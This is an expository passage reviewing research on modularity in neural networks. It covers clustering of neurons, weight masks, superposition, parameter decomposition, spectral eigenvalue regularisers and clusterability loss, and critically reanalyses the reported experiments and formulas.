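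The coherence results depended on the test. A single image could usually excite a cluster more strongly than a random group. But for clusters found from the weights, the average advantage was never much above 20 per cent, and in the CIFAR-10 networks one clustering method did worse than random grouping. Clusters found from activations did much better there, partly because the method groups neurons that already respond together. In the main experiments, ablating a cluster also tended to affect the classes more evenly than ablating a random group did. So if the clusters had jobs, those jobs probably did not include recognising particular classes. Hod and colleagues acknowledged that neither property identifies a group's job or guarantees that a person could understand it.

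They came closer to identifying a job on the task with two digits side by side, where the network gives the last digit of their sum. Nearly all the first-layer clusters responded mainly to one side of the image, more so than random groups. This is the division of labour that Filan and colleagues had suspected. The result is less surprising for clusters found from the weights, because the graph includes the input pixels, and neurons that take input from the same side connect to the same pixels. It also doesn't show what happens in later layers, where the network has to combine the digits.

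Redundancy could explain some of these findings. If several neurons are near-copies, clustering tends to group them together. Ablating the cluster then removes every copy, whereas ablating a random group leaves some working. To check this, Hod and colleagues trained VGG networks on CIFAR-10 without dropout or L2, which should make them less redundant. The average cluster found from the weights was more important than before, and about as important as a random group, but fewer clusters stood out as unusually important. The researchers concluded that redundancy was not the only cause of their results, though the evidence for this is mixed for clusters found from the weights.

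### What drives a neuron and what it affects

A neuron's job could mean what makes it respond or what its response changes, and two neurons can be alike in one sense but not the other. For example, one neuron might respond to a loop at the top of a handwritten digit and another to a straight stroke below it. They respond to different parts of the image, so an "upstream" measure of similarity separates them. Both raise the network's score for the digit 9, so a "downstream" measure groups them.

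Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared the two approaches in 249 small networks trained on MNIST. Their upstream measures tested whether two neurons' activations varied together across images and whether the same small changes to the pixels affected both. Their downstream measures tested whether the two neurons influenced the same outputs and whether one neuron's effect on the loss depended on the other's activation. The researchers used each measure with and without a rescaling step, making eight in total. For each of the eight, they divided every hidden layer into the groups that gave the highest Q, using similarity between neurons in place of connection weight.

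The upstream measures largely agreed with one another about which neurons belonged together, and so did the downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two families. Untrained networks showed the same split, and training narrowed it only slightly. An investigator might therefore find that a label such as "loop detector" fits a group defined by its inputs, yet learn very little from it about which neurons jointly determine an answer. Lange and colleagues concede that MNIST may have no natural modular solution, so the two kinds of grouping might agree more on a task with clearer parts.

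They had also expected dropout to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons, but it raised Q more than L1 or L2 did. The number of groups hardly changed, so they concluded that dropout was making the neurons within each group behave like copies, perhaps so that one can fill in when another is off. They suggest this may also explain why dropout made the weights more modular in Filan and colleagues' experiments. If so, some of the clearest structural modularity in ordinarily trained networks comes from duplication rather than a division of work.

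Lange and colleagues foresee a practical obstacle to skipping the wiring and training a network to raise Q for functional similarity directly. Early in training, some neurons will fall into groups by accident, and the penalty would then push them to be more alike, entrenching those accidental groups.

### Starting from a task instead of a group

Hod et al. and Lange et al. began with groups of neurons and then looked for their functions. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) had instead chosen a function first and then searched for the weights responsible for it.

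One method freezes a trained network's weights and gives each weight a switch. A second round of training adjusts only the switches. It rewards good performance on the chosen task and slightly penalises each switch that stays on, so the switches for weights the task doesn't need end up off. The final settings, called a mask, are all fully on or fully off, because a partial setting would rescale the weight and might change what the network does. If the remaining weights can still do the task, they are sufficient for it. Inverting the mask removes exactly those weights and shows whether they were necessary.

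One experiment used networks that had learned to add two separate pairs of numbers, giving a + b at one set of outputs and c + d at another. (The sums were modulo 100, so guessing would be right 1 per cent of the time.) Csordás and colleagues trained a mask on the first sum alone. In a type of recurrent network called an LSTM, the results were nearly perfect:

| Weights left on | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
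|---|---|---|
| Those selected for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All the others | 2% | 100% |

The selected weights were sufficient and necessary for the first sum, a + b. A search over masks might assemble a working adder that the full network doesn't use, but then the remaining weights should still have been able to compute a + b, and they couldn't. The separation was less clean in an ordinary feedforward network, which scored 20 and 94 per cent with the inverted mask.

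This is strong functional separation in a network that nobody had trained to be modular, but both parts do addition. Someone trying to understand the network would therefore have to work out two adders instead of one. When Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply the same pair of numbers, the two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the layers between. Sharing seemed to depend more on where numbers entered and left the network than on whether the operations were alike. The researchers suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the network would have to convert numbers from different places to the same format before a single adder could process them.

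Networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves showed a similar lack of reuse. The researchers first trained the networks on the full set of commands, then trained a mask on examples in which "jump" appeared only by itself while other commands appeared in combinations. If the network had used one general rule for "twice", the weights that the mask kept should have handled "jump twice", but performance fell sharply on the combinations missing from the mask's training examples. In the LSTM, the mask had also removed almost half of the output-layer weights that produce the jump move, which suggests that the network used extra weights to recognise particular combinations.

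Csordás and colleagues also found weights specific to single classes in networks trained on CIFAR-10. When they removed the weights that only the aeroplane class needed, the network began to mistake aeroplanes for birds and ships, which also often appear against blue backgrounds. Performance on other classes barely changed. Hod and colleagues found no such link between their clusters and classes, but the two results are compatible because weights that serve one class can be scattered over many neurons that also serve others. Csordás and colleagues see a neuron as more like a wire that several computations can share, with the weights doing the computing.

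### When separate wiring produces separate work

Béna and Goodman controlled the wiring in their experiments. In the 2025 version, each of two modules had 25 neurons and received its own digit. They measured specialisation in three ways: by training an extra network to identify each digit from one module's activations, by training a readout on both modules and then ablating one, and by checking how similar a module's activations stayed when one digit was fixed and the other changed. By all three measures, specialisation was weak even when Q was above 0.4, close to its maximum of 0.5 for two modules.

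Scarce resources changed this, and the effect depended on the architecture. When each module received only its own digit, specialisation depended mainly on the number of connections between the modules, since information about the other digit could arrive only through them. When both modules received both digits, module size mattered more, and the modules specialised once a single module was too small to recognise both digits. Specialisation also fell when the two digits were often the same, because recognising one then revealed much about the other.

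Csordás and colleagues had found that limited capacity led to sharing instead. They trained a network on a series of digit tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled, giving each task a new first layer so that the later layers could in principle be reused. The tasks shared few weights until the network ran out of free ones. In both this study and Béna and Goodman's, networks with spare capacity duplicated work and networks without it could not, even though the results seem opposite. Whether limited capacity leads to sharing or specialisation probably depends on whether the tasks call for the same computation.

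The tests can miss some kinds of specialisation. When Béna and Goodman let the modules compete to give the final answer, one module often made all the decisions while the other supplied it with information. The measures counted this division of labour as a lack of specialisation because the deciding module could identify both digits. Results also depend on when the test is done. In networks with many connections between the modules, specialisation collapsed as soon as the modules exchanged information. When only one digit had appeared, both modules worked on it.

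Other research gives further reason to doubt that modular structure leads to specialisation. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, a mathematical study of simplified linear modules, found that specialisation is difficult to achieve and derived conditions for it. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) states that enforcing clusterability lowers accuracy without giving the modules meaningful roles. Its method instead makes groups of neurons compete for inputs so that their activations become correlated with classes.

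### Features that share neurons

All of the tests on groups of neurons assume that a network's real parts are made of whole neurons. Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, is the main reason to doubt this. A toy example has five features and only two neurons. Each feature produces its own combination of activations:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
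| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 |

The five combinations form a regular pentagon when plotted. To check for a feature, the network multiplies the two activations by the numbers in that feature's row, adds the results, subtracts 0.31 and replaces negative totals with zero. If only feature 1 is present, its reading is 0.69 and the other four are zero. If features 1 and 3 occur together, the network misses both and wrongly detects feature 2. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are present at a time.

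No grouping of these two neurons could separate the five features. Every feature uses neuron 1 and all but one use neuron 2, so ablating either neuron damages several features at once. Each neuron would therefore seem important but incoherent in its function, although the network handles each feature in an orderly way. In a real network, the same problem could make a layer's functions look entangled when they are separable. Saha, Bergen and Khosla found that combinations of neurons can have separable functions where single neurons do not, which fits this objection.

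It also means that penalising connections between groups of neurons could reduce a network's capacity, even on a task with naturally distinct parts. If features have to stay within a group, fewer combinations of neurons are available to represent them. The penalty might still be worthwhile, since the resulting network could be easier to understand.

### Looking for parts among the weights

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) tried to find a network's parts without assuming that they are groups of neurons. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), works on a network after training and leaves it unchanged. It treats all the weights as one long list and looks for several lists of the same length, called components, that add up to it. A component can involve any number of neurons in any number of layers. Two components can also share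 a neuron or even a weight, whereas the masks of Csordás and colleagues can only keep or remove a whole weight.

Many sets of lists add up to the original, but most are useless, so APD trains the components to satisfy three conditions. First, they must sum to the network's weights. Second, only a few of them should be needed for any one input. To enforce this, APD estimates how much each component affects the output, runs the network with only the most influential ones, and adjusts these until the output matches the original network's. Third, each component should be simple, meaning that it reads from and writes to as few directions in the network's activations as possible.

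In the toy network with five features and two neurons, the ideal answer is five components, each containing the weights for one feature and zeros elsewhere. APD recovered these almost exactly. The components' weights pointed in nearly the same directions as the original weights, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 is a perfect match), but were about 10 per cent too small. This small case was brittle and needed a change to the method, while a larger version with 40 features and 10 neurons gave similar figures without that change.

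Braun and colleagues next tried APD on a network that computed a simple function of each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. APD found a component for each function. The researchers then switched off half of the components at a time. The output changed little when the components for the active inputs stayed on, but a lot when they were switched off. The components therefore came close to passing the crossed test that groups of neurons often fail, though some also computed part of a second function. When the researchers spread the 50 neurons over two layers, APD found components that spanned both layers, but more of them combined two functions.

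In all these cases, Braun and colleagues knew the right answer in advance, which nobody does for a language model. They list the amount of computation required and sensitivity to the method's settings as obstacles to using it on larger networks. A successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, replaces the estimates of influence with random ablations. It learns to predict which components are needed for an input, turns the others down by random amounts, and trains the components so that the output stays the same.

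## Penalising the eigenvalues of the connection graph

A regulariser changes a network while it trains, unlike parameter decomposition, which analyses a finished network. Gradient descent can't easily minimise the n-cut directly, because the n-cut depends on the grouping, and the best grouping can change abruptly when the weights change slightly. Filan and colleagues therefore penalised eigenvalues of the connection graph, which change gradually with the weights and limit how low the n-cut can go. Tam and Dunson (2020) had penalised a related eigenvalue a year earlier, in *Fiedler Regularization*, but to make networks more accurate rather than more modular.

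### What a small eigenvalue means

The graph Laplacian is L = D − A, where A and D are the tables of edge strengths and degrees from spectral clustering. If each neuron i has a number xᵢ, the Laplacian gives the total difference between connected neurons:

xᵀLx = sum over edges of edge strength × (xᵢ − xⱼ)²

Suppose x is 1 for every neuron in a group and 0 for all others. Only the edges that leave the group contribute to the sum, so it equals their total weight. For group A in the earlier eight-neuron example, the sum is 4.

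If x is an eigenvector of the normalised Laplacian, D⁻¹L, its eigenvalue is

λ = (sum over edges of edge strength × (xᵢ − xⱼ)²) ÷ (sum over neurons of degree × xᵢ²)

The eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2. The smallest is always 0, because giving every neuron the same number makes all the differences 0. If the second is also close to 0, the numbers can vary across the network while staying nearly equal wherever connections are strong, which requires a weak boundary somewhere. *Spectral bounds of multi-way Cheeger constants via cyclomatic number* (2024) notes that the k-th eigenvalue is exactly 0 if and only if the graph has at least k disconnected pieces. A small k-th eigenvalue therefore means the network is close to separating into k pieces.

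The Cheeger inequalities make "close" precise. Take every group with at most half of the network's volume, and let φ be the smallest share of its weight that any of them sends outside. Then

λ₂/2 ≤ φ ≤ √(2λ₂)

If λ₂ is 0.02, φ is between 0.01 and 0.2, and some division into two groups has an n-cut of at most 0.4. In the eight-neuron example, λ₂ is 2/3 and φ is 1/3, which is exactly the lower limit. The upper limit is 1.15, which gives no information because φ is a share of a group's weight and cannot exceed 1.

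*Multi-way spectral partitioning and higher-order Cheeger inequalities* (2011) extended this result to k groups. Let ρ(k) be the outside share of the leakiest group when k separate groups are chosen to make that share as small as possible. *Approximate Spectral Clustering* (2015) gives the limits as

λₖ/2 ≤ ρ(k) ≤ O(k²) × √λₖ

where O(k²) means k² times some constant. This is the reason to expect that lowering the k-th eigenvalue will lower the n-cut for k groups. The guarantee weakens quickly as k grows, however. For twelve groups, k² is 144, so even with a constant of 1, the upper limit is informative only when λ₁₂ is below about 0.00005. In practice, the inequalities motivate the penalty more than they guarantee its success.

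### From the eigenvalue back to the weights

Gradient descent needs to know how each weight affects the eigenvalue. For a symmetric matrix S with distinct eigenvalues, there is a simple formula. If u is the eigenvector for λ, scaled to length 1, then

∂λ/∂S = uuᵀ

This is the outer product of the eigenvector with itself, a table whose entry in row i and column j is uᵢuⱼ. The normalised Laplacian is not symmetric, but it has the same eigenvalues as a matrix that is:

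L_sym = D^(−1/2) L D^(−1/2)

Its diagonal entries are 1, and its other entries are −Aᵢⱼ/√(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ is the degree of neuron i.

A weight affects this matrix in two ways. Increasing its absolute value strengthens the edge between its two neurons, which changes their shared entry. It also raises both neurons' degrees, which changes their entries with all their other neighbours. Multiplying each change by the matching uᵢuⱼ and adding the results gives the effect on the eigenvalue. With xᵢ = uᵢ/√dᵢ, the sum simplifies to

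∂λ/∂wᵢⱼ = sign(wᵢⱼ) × [(xᵢ − xⱼ)² − λ(xᵢ² + xⱼ²)]

The gradient includes the sign of each weight because the graph uses absolute weights. In the eight-neuron example, the gradient of λ₂ is +1/9 for a weight between the groups and −1/18 for a weight inside one. Gradient descent therefore weakens the connections between groups and strengthens those within them. Reducing all eight crossing weights from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers both λ₂ and the n-cut from 0.67 to 0.57.

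The formula in Filan and colleagues' appendix counts only half of the effect through the degrees. This looks like a slip, since the formula implies that doubling every weight would change the eigenvalue, when in fact the eigenvalue stays the same. In the example, the printed formula gives about 0.097 and −0.069 instead of 0.111 and −0.056. The signs are still correct, so it would push the weights in the right directions.

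### Why the weights need rescaling

A network can lower its n-cut without changing what it computes. If a hidden neuron's activation function only replaces negative totals with zero, multiplying the neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the graph but not the network's output.

One example is a chain of four neurons (an input, two hidden neurons and an output) with zero biases and three weights of 1. Splitting the chain in the middle gives an n-cut of 2/3. Multiplying the first hidden neuron's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 changes the weights to 10, 0.1 and 1, which lowers the n-cut of the same split to about 0.05. The network is now almost perfectly modular by this measure, although the function it computes is exactly the same.

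To block this shortcut, Filan and colleagues rescaled the network after every training step. They scaled each hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias so that their squares summed to 2, then adjusted the outgoing weights to compensate. Both versions of the chain then have the weights √2, √2 and 1/2. They chose a sum of 2 to preserve the benefits of a standard method for setting a network's starting weights.

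### What the experiment found

The test network had three hidden layers of 64 neurons and classified MNIST digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. Filan and colleagues penalised the second, third and fourth eigenvalues:

total loss = task loss + 0.1 × (λ₂ + λ₃ + λ₄)

They trained ten networks with the penalty and ten without it, each for ten passes through the data and then ten more with pruning. They measured the n-cut for twelve groups, as in their other experiments, although the penalty targets a division into at most four. The averages were as follows.

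| Penalty | Pruned | n-cut | n-cut of shuffles (mean ± s.d.) | Networks below all 50 shuffles | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.020 | 10.035 ± 0.030 | 2 of 10 | 0.955 | 0.957 |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 ± 0.12 | 4 of 10 | 0.930 | 0.934 |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 ± 0.23 | 1 of 10 | 0.961 | 0.959 |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 ± 0.20 | 7 of 10 | 0.888 | 0.896 |

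Filan and colleagues concluded that "little accuracy is lost" and that the regularised networks are more modular in both absolute and relative terms. Filan repeated the table and this conclusion in his dissertation three years later. The claim about absolute modularity is right, since the penalty lowered the n-cut by 1.09 before pruning and by 1.60 after. In the pruned networks, the share of a typical group's weight that leaves the group fell from 59 to 46 per cent.

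The rest of the conclusion holds only in part. Before pruning, the regularised networks had an average n-cut of 8.93, while their shuffles averaged 8.14. On average, they were therefore less modular than random arrangements of their own weights, and only one of the ten had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. The penalty lowered the n-cut of the shuffles even more than that of the trained networks, so it had changed the sizes of the weights in a way that lowers the n-cut however they are arranged. It probably concentrated each neuron's input in a few large weights, which the rescaling allows. Incoming weights with a Euclidean norm of √2 have a total absolute value of 11.3 if they are spread evenly over 64 connections, but only 1.4 if all the weight is in one.

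Pruned networks did become more modular relative to their shuffles. The gap below the shuffles grew from 0.32 to 0.80, and seven networks were more modular than all their shuffles, compared with four without the penalty. With ten networks per condition, that difference in counts is weak evidence on its own. If the penalty had no effect, a difference at least this large in its favour would occur about 18 per cent of the time.

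But the penalty also reduced accuracy in the pruned networks. Test accuracy fell from 0.934 to 0.896. Training accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the regularised networks had trouble fitting even the training data. The penalty did not reduce accuracy before pruning, and it increased relative clusterability after pruning, but no networks in the experiment showed both benefits.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the other ten networks may not have been rescaled, since Filan and colleagues describe the rescaling as something they did when applying the penalty. If they weren't, the rescaling itself could explain some of the difference in n-cut, because the chain shows how strongly scale can affect the measure. Training a third set of networks with rescaling but no penalty would separate the two effects.

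### Cutting off a few neurons

A network can easily lower the penalty while leaving most of its connections unchanged. A pixel in the corner of a digit image is nearly always black, so it carries almost no information. Suppose one hidden neuron takes input only from that pixel, the pixel connects to no other neuron, and the neuron's outgoing weights shrink to zero. The pixel and the neuron then form a separate piece of the graph. Three such pairs, together with the rest of the network, make four pieces, which brings the second, third and fourth eigenvalues to zero. This uses only three of the 192 hidden neurons, and the other 189 can be as entangled as before.

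It would also improve the reported n-cut. Three of the twelve groups would be isolated pairs that add nothing to the total, and the chance level for the other nine is 8 instead of 11. The reductions in the experiment, 1.09 and 1.60, are well below this difference of 3. Filan and colleagues report no group sizes for these networks, so their figures can't rule out fragments of this kind. They had already seen L2 produce near-zero n-cuts by disconnecting small groups.

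Tam and Dunson recognised that their penalty could disconnect a network, at which point the second eigenvalue is zero and cannot go any lower. They proposed removing one of the pieces, such as the smaller one, from the graph and continuing with the rest. This would prevent a single fragment from satisfying the penalty permanently, but the network could keep splitting off small pieces.

Even a balanced division might not be useful. In Filan and colleagues' larger networks, the best two-way division probably separated early layers from late ones. A penalty on the second eigenvalue can reward weak connections between successive stages of a computation as readily as those between parallel parts. Stages might be useful units to study, but every ordinary layered network already has them.

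### The cost of computing eigenvalues

Filan and colleagues used a small network because calculating eigenvalues was too slow on large ones. With standard methods, the time grows with the cube of the number of neurons. The test network has 251 neurons, counting inputs and outputs, while their usual MNIST network has 1,818, so each calculation would take roughly 380 times as long. They add in a footnote that much of the slowness came from a coding problem, which they noticed only when the paper was ready to publish. The penalty may therefore be practical for larger networks than the experiment suggests.

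Tam and Dunson had found a way to avoid most of this work. They calculated the eigenvector only occasionally, for example once every 100 training steps, and held it fixed in between. Their penalty on the second eigenvalue then becomes

sum over edges of |wᵢⱼ| × (uᵢ − uⱼ)²

This is an L1 penalty with a different coefficient for each connection. The coefficient is close to zero for connections between neurons with similar values of u, and largest for those that cross the weak boundary. In the eight-neuron example, a weight between the groups adds half its absolute value to the penalty, and a weight inside a group adds nothing. The calculation needs only one pass over the weights. Tam and Dunson used the penalty on networks with hidden layers of 500 neurons and reported that training was only slightly slower than with L1 or dropout.

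On MNIST, their networks reached a test accuracy of 96.1 per cent, compared with 95.0 for L2, 94.5 for dropout and 90.3 for L1. They also came first on CIFAR-10, with 52.3 per cent against 50.6 for L2. L1 did better on a small set of tumour samples, but accuracy varied so much between runs that the ranking means little. These tables include no network trained without a regulariser. The results show that a spectral penalty can be practical to compute and compatible with good accuracy. Tam and Dunson did not look for modules, so the results do not show whether the penalty produces useful ones.

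Their penalty also differs from Filan and colleagues' in using the unnormalised Laplacian, whose eigenvalues shrink when all the weights shrink. A network can therefore reduce the penalty without becoming more modular. Tam and Dunson suggested that a similar method could work for the normalised Laplacian, which corresponds to the n-cut.

Later research has done little to settle whether spectral penalties make networks modular. Tam and Dunson (2023), in *Spectral Gap Regularization of Neural Networks*, added theoretical bounds on their method's error on new data and cited related penalties used in statistics to find block structure in tables of data. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) uses Laplacian eigenvalues to detect modules, not as a penalty. A layer with four clear clusters should have four eigenvalues near 0 and a fifth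 near 1. The large gap matters because a network with many weak boundaries could have a low fourth eigenvalue without having four natural parts. Filan and colleagues' penalty lowers the first few eigenvalues but does nothing to keep the next one high.

### Starting with modular weights

Filan and colleagues also tried a much cheaper method, which they called clusterable initialisation. It changes only the starting weights and needs no eigenvalues. They randomly gave each hidden neuron one of c tags, then multiplied the starting weights as follows:

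- between neurons with different tags, by β, a number between 0 and 1
- between neurons with the same tag, by 1 + (1 − β)(c − 1)

The second factor keeps the average absolute weight in a layer the same. Fully connected networks used c = 10 and β = 0.6, which shrinks weights between neurons with different tags to 0.6 times their original size and increases weights between neurons with the same tag to 4.6 times. About one connection in ten joins neurons with the same tag, so the average factor is 0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1. Before training begins, the share of weight on these connections rises from about 10 to 46 per cent. Training then proceeded as usual.

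Much of this structure survived training. On full-size MNIST images, the average n-cut was 8.72 before pruning and 5.75 after it, compared with 10.02 and 8.88 for networks with ordinary starting weights. Shuffled versions of the five networks averaged 10.07 and 9.20, and each network had a lower n-cut than all of its own shuffles, both before and after pruning. Test accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of that of ordinary networks. Results on Fashion-MNIST were similar. The eigenvalue penalty was tested on smaller networks and images, so its n-cuts are not directly comparable with these. However, only the initialisation improved relative clusterability without a clear loss of accuracy.

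The tags are random and have nothing to do with digits or clothing, so the groups start with no connection to any natural division of the task. Training might later give each group its own function, but Filan and colleagues did not test this. The result shows at least that a network can keep a strongly modular structure imposed at random and still classify images just as well.

The method barely worked in convolutional networks. Before pruning, the small ones trained on MNIST had an average n-cut of 10.53, slightly lower than their shuffles' 10.66. After pruning, their average was 10.15, higher than the shuffles' 10.00, and none of the five had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. The larger VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 did not have a lower n-cut than all their shuffles either before or after pruning. But Filan and colleagues used a weaker setting for these networks, β = 0.8, which makes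 a typical weight within a tag 3.5 times as large as one between tags, compared with 7.7 times in the fully connected networks. The poor results could therefore come from the weaker setting as well as from the architecture. They write in their conclusion that regularisation also failed to make convolutional networks modular, but they report no convolutional network trained with the eigenvalue penalty.

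## Penalising weights between fixed groups of neurons

An eigenvalue penalty doesn't specify where the network should divide, so training can satisfy it by cutting off a few neurons. A simpler approach fixes the groups in advance and penalises the weights between them. Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, tried this on small image classifiers. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, changed the formula and extended the experiments to language models. Both titles claim that modular training makes networks easier to interpret. In July 2025, the researchers revised the second paper, removing that claim from the title and reporting that the regularised networks were no more specialised than ordinary ones.

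### From enmeshment loss to clusterability loss

The 2024 paper calls its penalty "enmeshment loss". It uses a measure E, the sum of the weights inside groups divided by the sum of all weights. Confusingly, a higher E means the groups are less enmeshed. The printed formula keeps the weights' signs, which can hide strong connections. If the weights inside groups add up to 10 and the only two weights between groups are +5 and −5, they cancel and E is 1, as it would be if the groups were completely separate.

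The 2025 version squares the weights, so they can't cancel. This gives the clusterability score C, which enters the training loss with a minus sign because higher is better:

total loss = cross-entropy − λC

Cross-entropy is the usual task loss for classification and is low when the network gives a high probability to the correct answer. If the penalty covers several layers, each layer contributes its own C. Calculating the penalty takes time proportional to the number of weights, which is much less than computing eigenvalues takes. Later research has used this loss as a baseline.

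In 2024, the researchers trained each network for one pass through the data, to let important connections form, and divided a layer into groups with a version of Filan and colleagues' spectral clustering. They then trained the network for ten more passes with the penalty switched on. In 2025, they found that a better initial grouping gave a slightly higher starting score, but the advantage disappeared during training. The results also did not depend on how long the network had trained before the penalty began. The researchers therefore assigned neurons to groups arbitrarily. With 64 neurons and four groups, the first 16 neurons form one group, the next 16 another, and so on.

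Assigning neurons to groups arbitrarily is harmless in an untrained network, because the neurons in a hidden layer are still interchangeable. It is less clearly harmless in a trained language model, where neurons already have functions and an arbitrary boundary will separate some that work together. Further training then has to weaken the connections across the boundary and rebuild whatever depended on them.

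### How the penalty moves the weights

The gradient of C shows what the penalty does to each weight. Let A be the sum of squared weights inside groups and B the sum of all squared weights, so that C = A/B. For a weight w, let I be 1 if it lies inside a group and 0 if it lies between groups. Increasing w slightly changes B at the rate 2w and A at the rate 2wI. The rule for differentiating a fraction then gives

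∂C/∂w = (2wI × B − A × 2w) ÷ B² = 2w(I − C) ÷ B

Gradient descent on the total loss moves each weight in the direction that raises C. Whatever a weight's sign, it moves away from zero if it is inside a group, where I − C is positive, and toward zero if it is between groups, where I − C is negative. In the earlier example with eight weights of 1 inside groups and eight of 0.5 between them, B is 10 and C is 0.8. The gradient of C is +0.04 for each weight inside a group and −0.08 for each weight between groups.

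The penalty has no effect on the layer's overall scale. Doubling every weight multiplies A and B by four and leaves C unchanged, so the sum of each weight times its gradient is always zero. In the example, the inside weights contribute 8 × 1 × 0.04 = 0.32 and the others contribute 8 × 0.5 × (−0.08) = −0.32. A small step therefore moves squared weight from between the groups to inside them without changing the total.

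An L2 penalty with coefficient μ pulls each weight toward zero with a force of 2μw. The clusterability loss does the same to weights between groups, with μ = λC/B, and pushes weights within groups away from zero. Like L2, it therefore tends to make the weights between groups small rather than exactly zero.

The penalty was also very strong. The February 2025 paper gives λ as 40 in the text and 20 in the table of settings. With four equal groups, C starts near 0.25, so raising it to 1 lowers the total loss by 30 or 15. Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a cross-entropy of only 2.3, so going from guessing to perfect classification would lower the loss by far less. C's rise to nearly 1 is therefore unsurprising, as are the similar results the researchers found for different values of λ.

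### Cheap ways to raise the score

Fixed groups of equal size prevent the network from raising C by isolating a few neurons, but C can still rise without the network becoming usefully modular. For example, the network can use only one group, and C is 1 when that group holds all of a layer's weight. Only the task loss penalises this, and only when the task needs more neurons than one group contains.

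Rescaling weights can also raise C without changing the function the network computes. Suppose one hidden neuron has a single incoming weight of 1, from its own group, and a second has two incoming weights of 1, one from each group. C is then 2/3. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 raises C to 101/102, or about 0.99. Filan and colleagues rescaled their networks after every step to block a similar shortcut. Golechha and colleagues don't describe doing this in the 2024 or February 2025 papers, so rescaling may account for part of their high scores.

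### How modular the networks became

The MNIST network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The CIFAR-10 network had one convolutional layer with 16 channels, followed by two fully connected layers of 64 neurons. Both used four groups. In the 2024 experiments, the score reached 0.99, and Golechha and colleagues report that the regularised networks performed about as well as the originals.

They also report that the regularised CIFAR-10 network was more than 95 per cent accurate on every class. This is probably accuracy on the training photographs, because a network with one convolutional layer usually does far worse on new ones. The best CIFAR-10 accuracy in Tam and Dunson's experiments, with fully connected networks, was 52.3 per cent. If the 95 per cent figure is training accuracy, the network could be modular and still fit its training data, but we don't know whether modularity reduces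 accuracy on new photographs.

Golechha and colleagues next trained a one-layer transformer, with four attention heads and a 128-dimensional residual stream, to add two numbers modulo 113. Every component became completely clusterable, and the network still solved the task perfectly. It also seemed to use the same method as ordinary transformers. Earlier research had found that these learn to represent the numbers as sine and cosine waves, and the modular network's representations of its inputs had a very similar pattern.

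The penalty didn't hurt performance on this task, but it may not have divided the work among the groups. If every component is perfectly modular and the groups line up from one component to the next, the network is equivalent to four narrow networks side by side, whose outputs are added at the end. All four could be doing the same calculation. One way to find out would be to check whether each group uses its own frequencies.

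The language model experiments started from trained models. In GPT-2 small, the researchers applied the penalty to the layers of ordinary neurons while training the model further on Wikipedia text. Each of these layers has an input matrix, which reads from the residual stream, and an output matrix, which writes back to it. They trained each matrix until C stopped rising or performance began to fall, and recorded the highest C reached without hurting performance. Input matrices reached a higher C than output matrices in every layer except the first. The attention heads had no groups and could still carry information between any parts of the residual stream, so GPT-2's modules were separate within each layer but not across the whole model.

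For Pythia-70m, the researchers report C before and after two passes through the data with the penalty. The last column below estimates the share of total absolute weight that still connected different groups afterwards. This estimate assumes that weights within and between groups differ in size but have similarly shaped distributions.

| Groups | C before | C after | Estimated absolute weight still crossing |
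|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.601 | 0.983 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.240 | 0.966 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.211 | 0.963 | 28% |
| 6 | 0.161 | 0.955 | 33% |
| 8 | 0.120 | 0.946 | 39% |

With eight groups, the model looks about 95 per cent separated by one measure and about 60 per cent by the other. The better measure depends on the activations. If a layer's inputs vary independently and by equal amounts, C is exactly the share of the variation in its neurons' totals that comes from their own groups, because many small, unrelated influences largely cancel. If the inputs tend to rise and fall together, their small contributions add up, and the absolute weights are more informative. Either way, the penalty greatly increased the structural modularity of a language model, which the eigenvalue penalty has not been shown to do. The July version also covers Google's language model Gemma, with a chemistry dataset.

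### What each group could do alone

To see whether the groups had separate functions, the researchers used ablation to test whether each was necessary or sufficient for each class. On CIFAR-10, individual groups seemed to handle particular classes almost entirely alone. One was both necessary and sufficient for trucks, and another for deer. A third did well on ships and helped with aeroplanes and birds. The MNIST groups showed a similar pattern for digits.

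However, the researchers measured accuracy separately for each class, and a group can score well on that measure without recognising anything. Suppose the network answers "ship" for every photograph when only one group is on. Its accuracy on ships is then 100 per cent, so the group looks sufficient. If the network never answers "ship" with that group off, the group also looks necessary. Yet the group only raises the score for "ship", regardless of the input. Counting how often the network calls other objects ships would reveal this.

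The February paper suggests that ships, aeroplanes and birds are grouped together because all three have a pointed front. A shared blue background is at least as likely an explanation, as it was when Csordás and colleagues' network confused aeroplanes with birds and ships.

The researchers compared the modular GPT-2 with a copy trained on the same text without the penalty. They divided each model into four groups, selected 1,000 samples that the intact model predicted correctly, and left only one group on at a time. In the main text of the February paper, they conclude that most predictions needed only one or two groups in the modular model, while many needed three or four in the copy.

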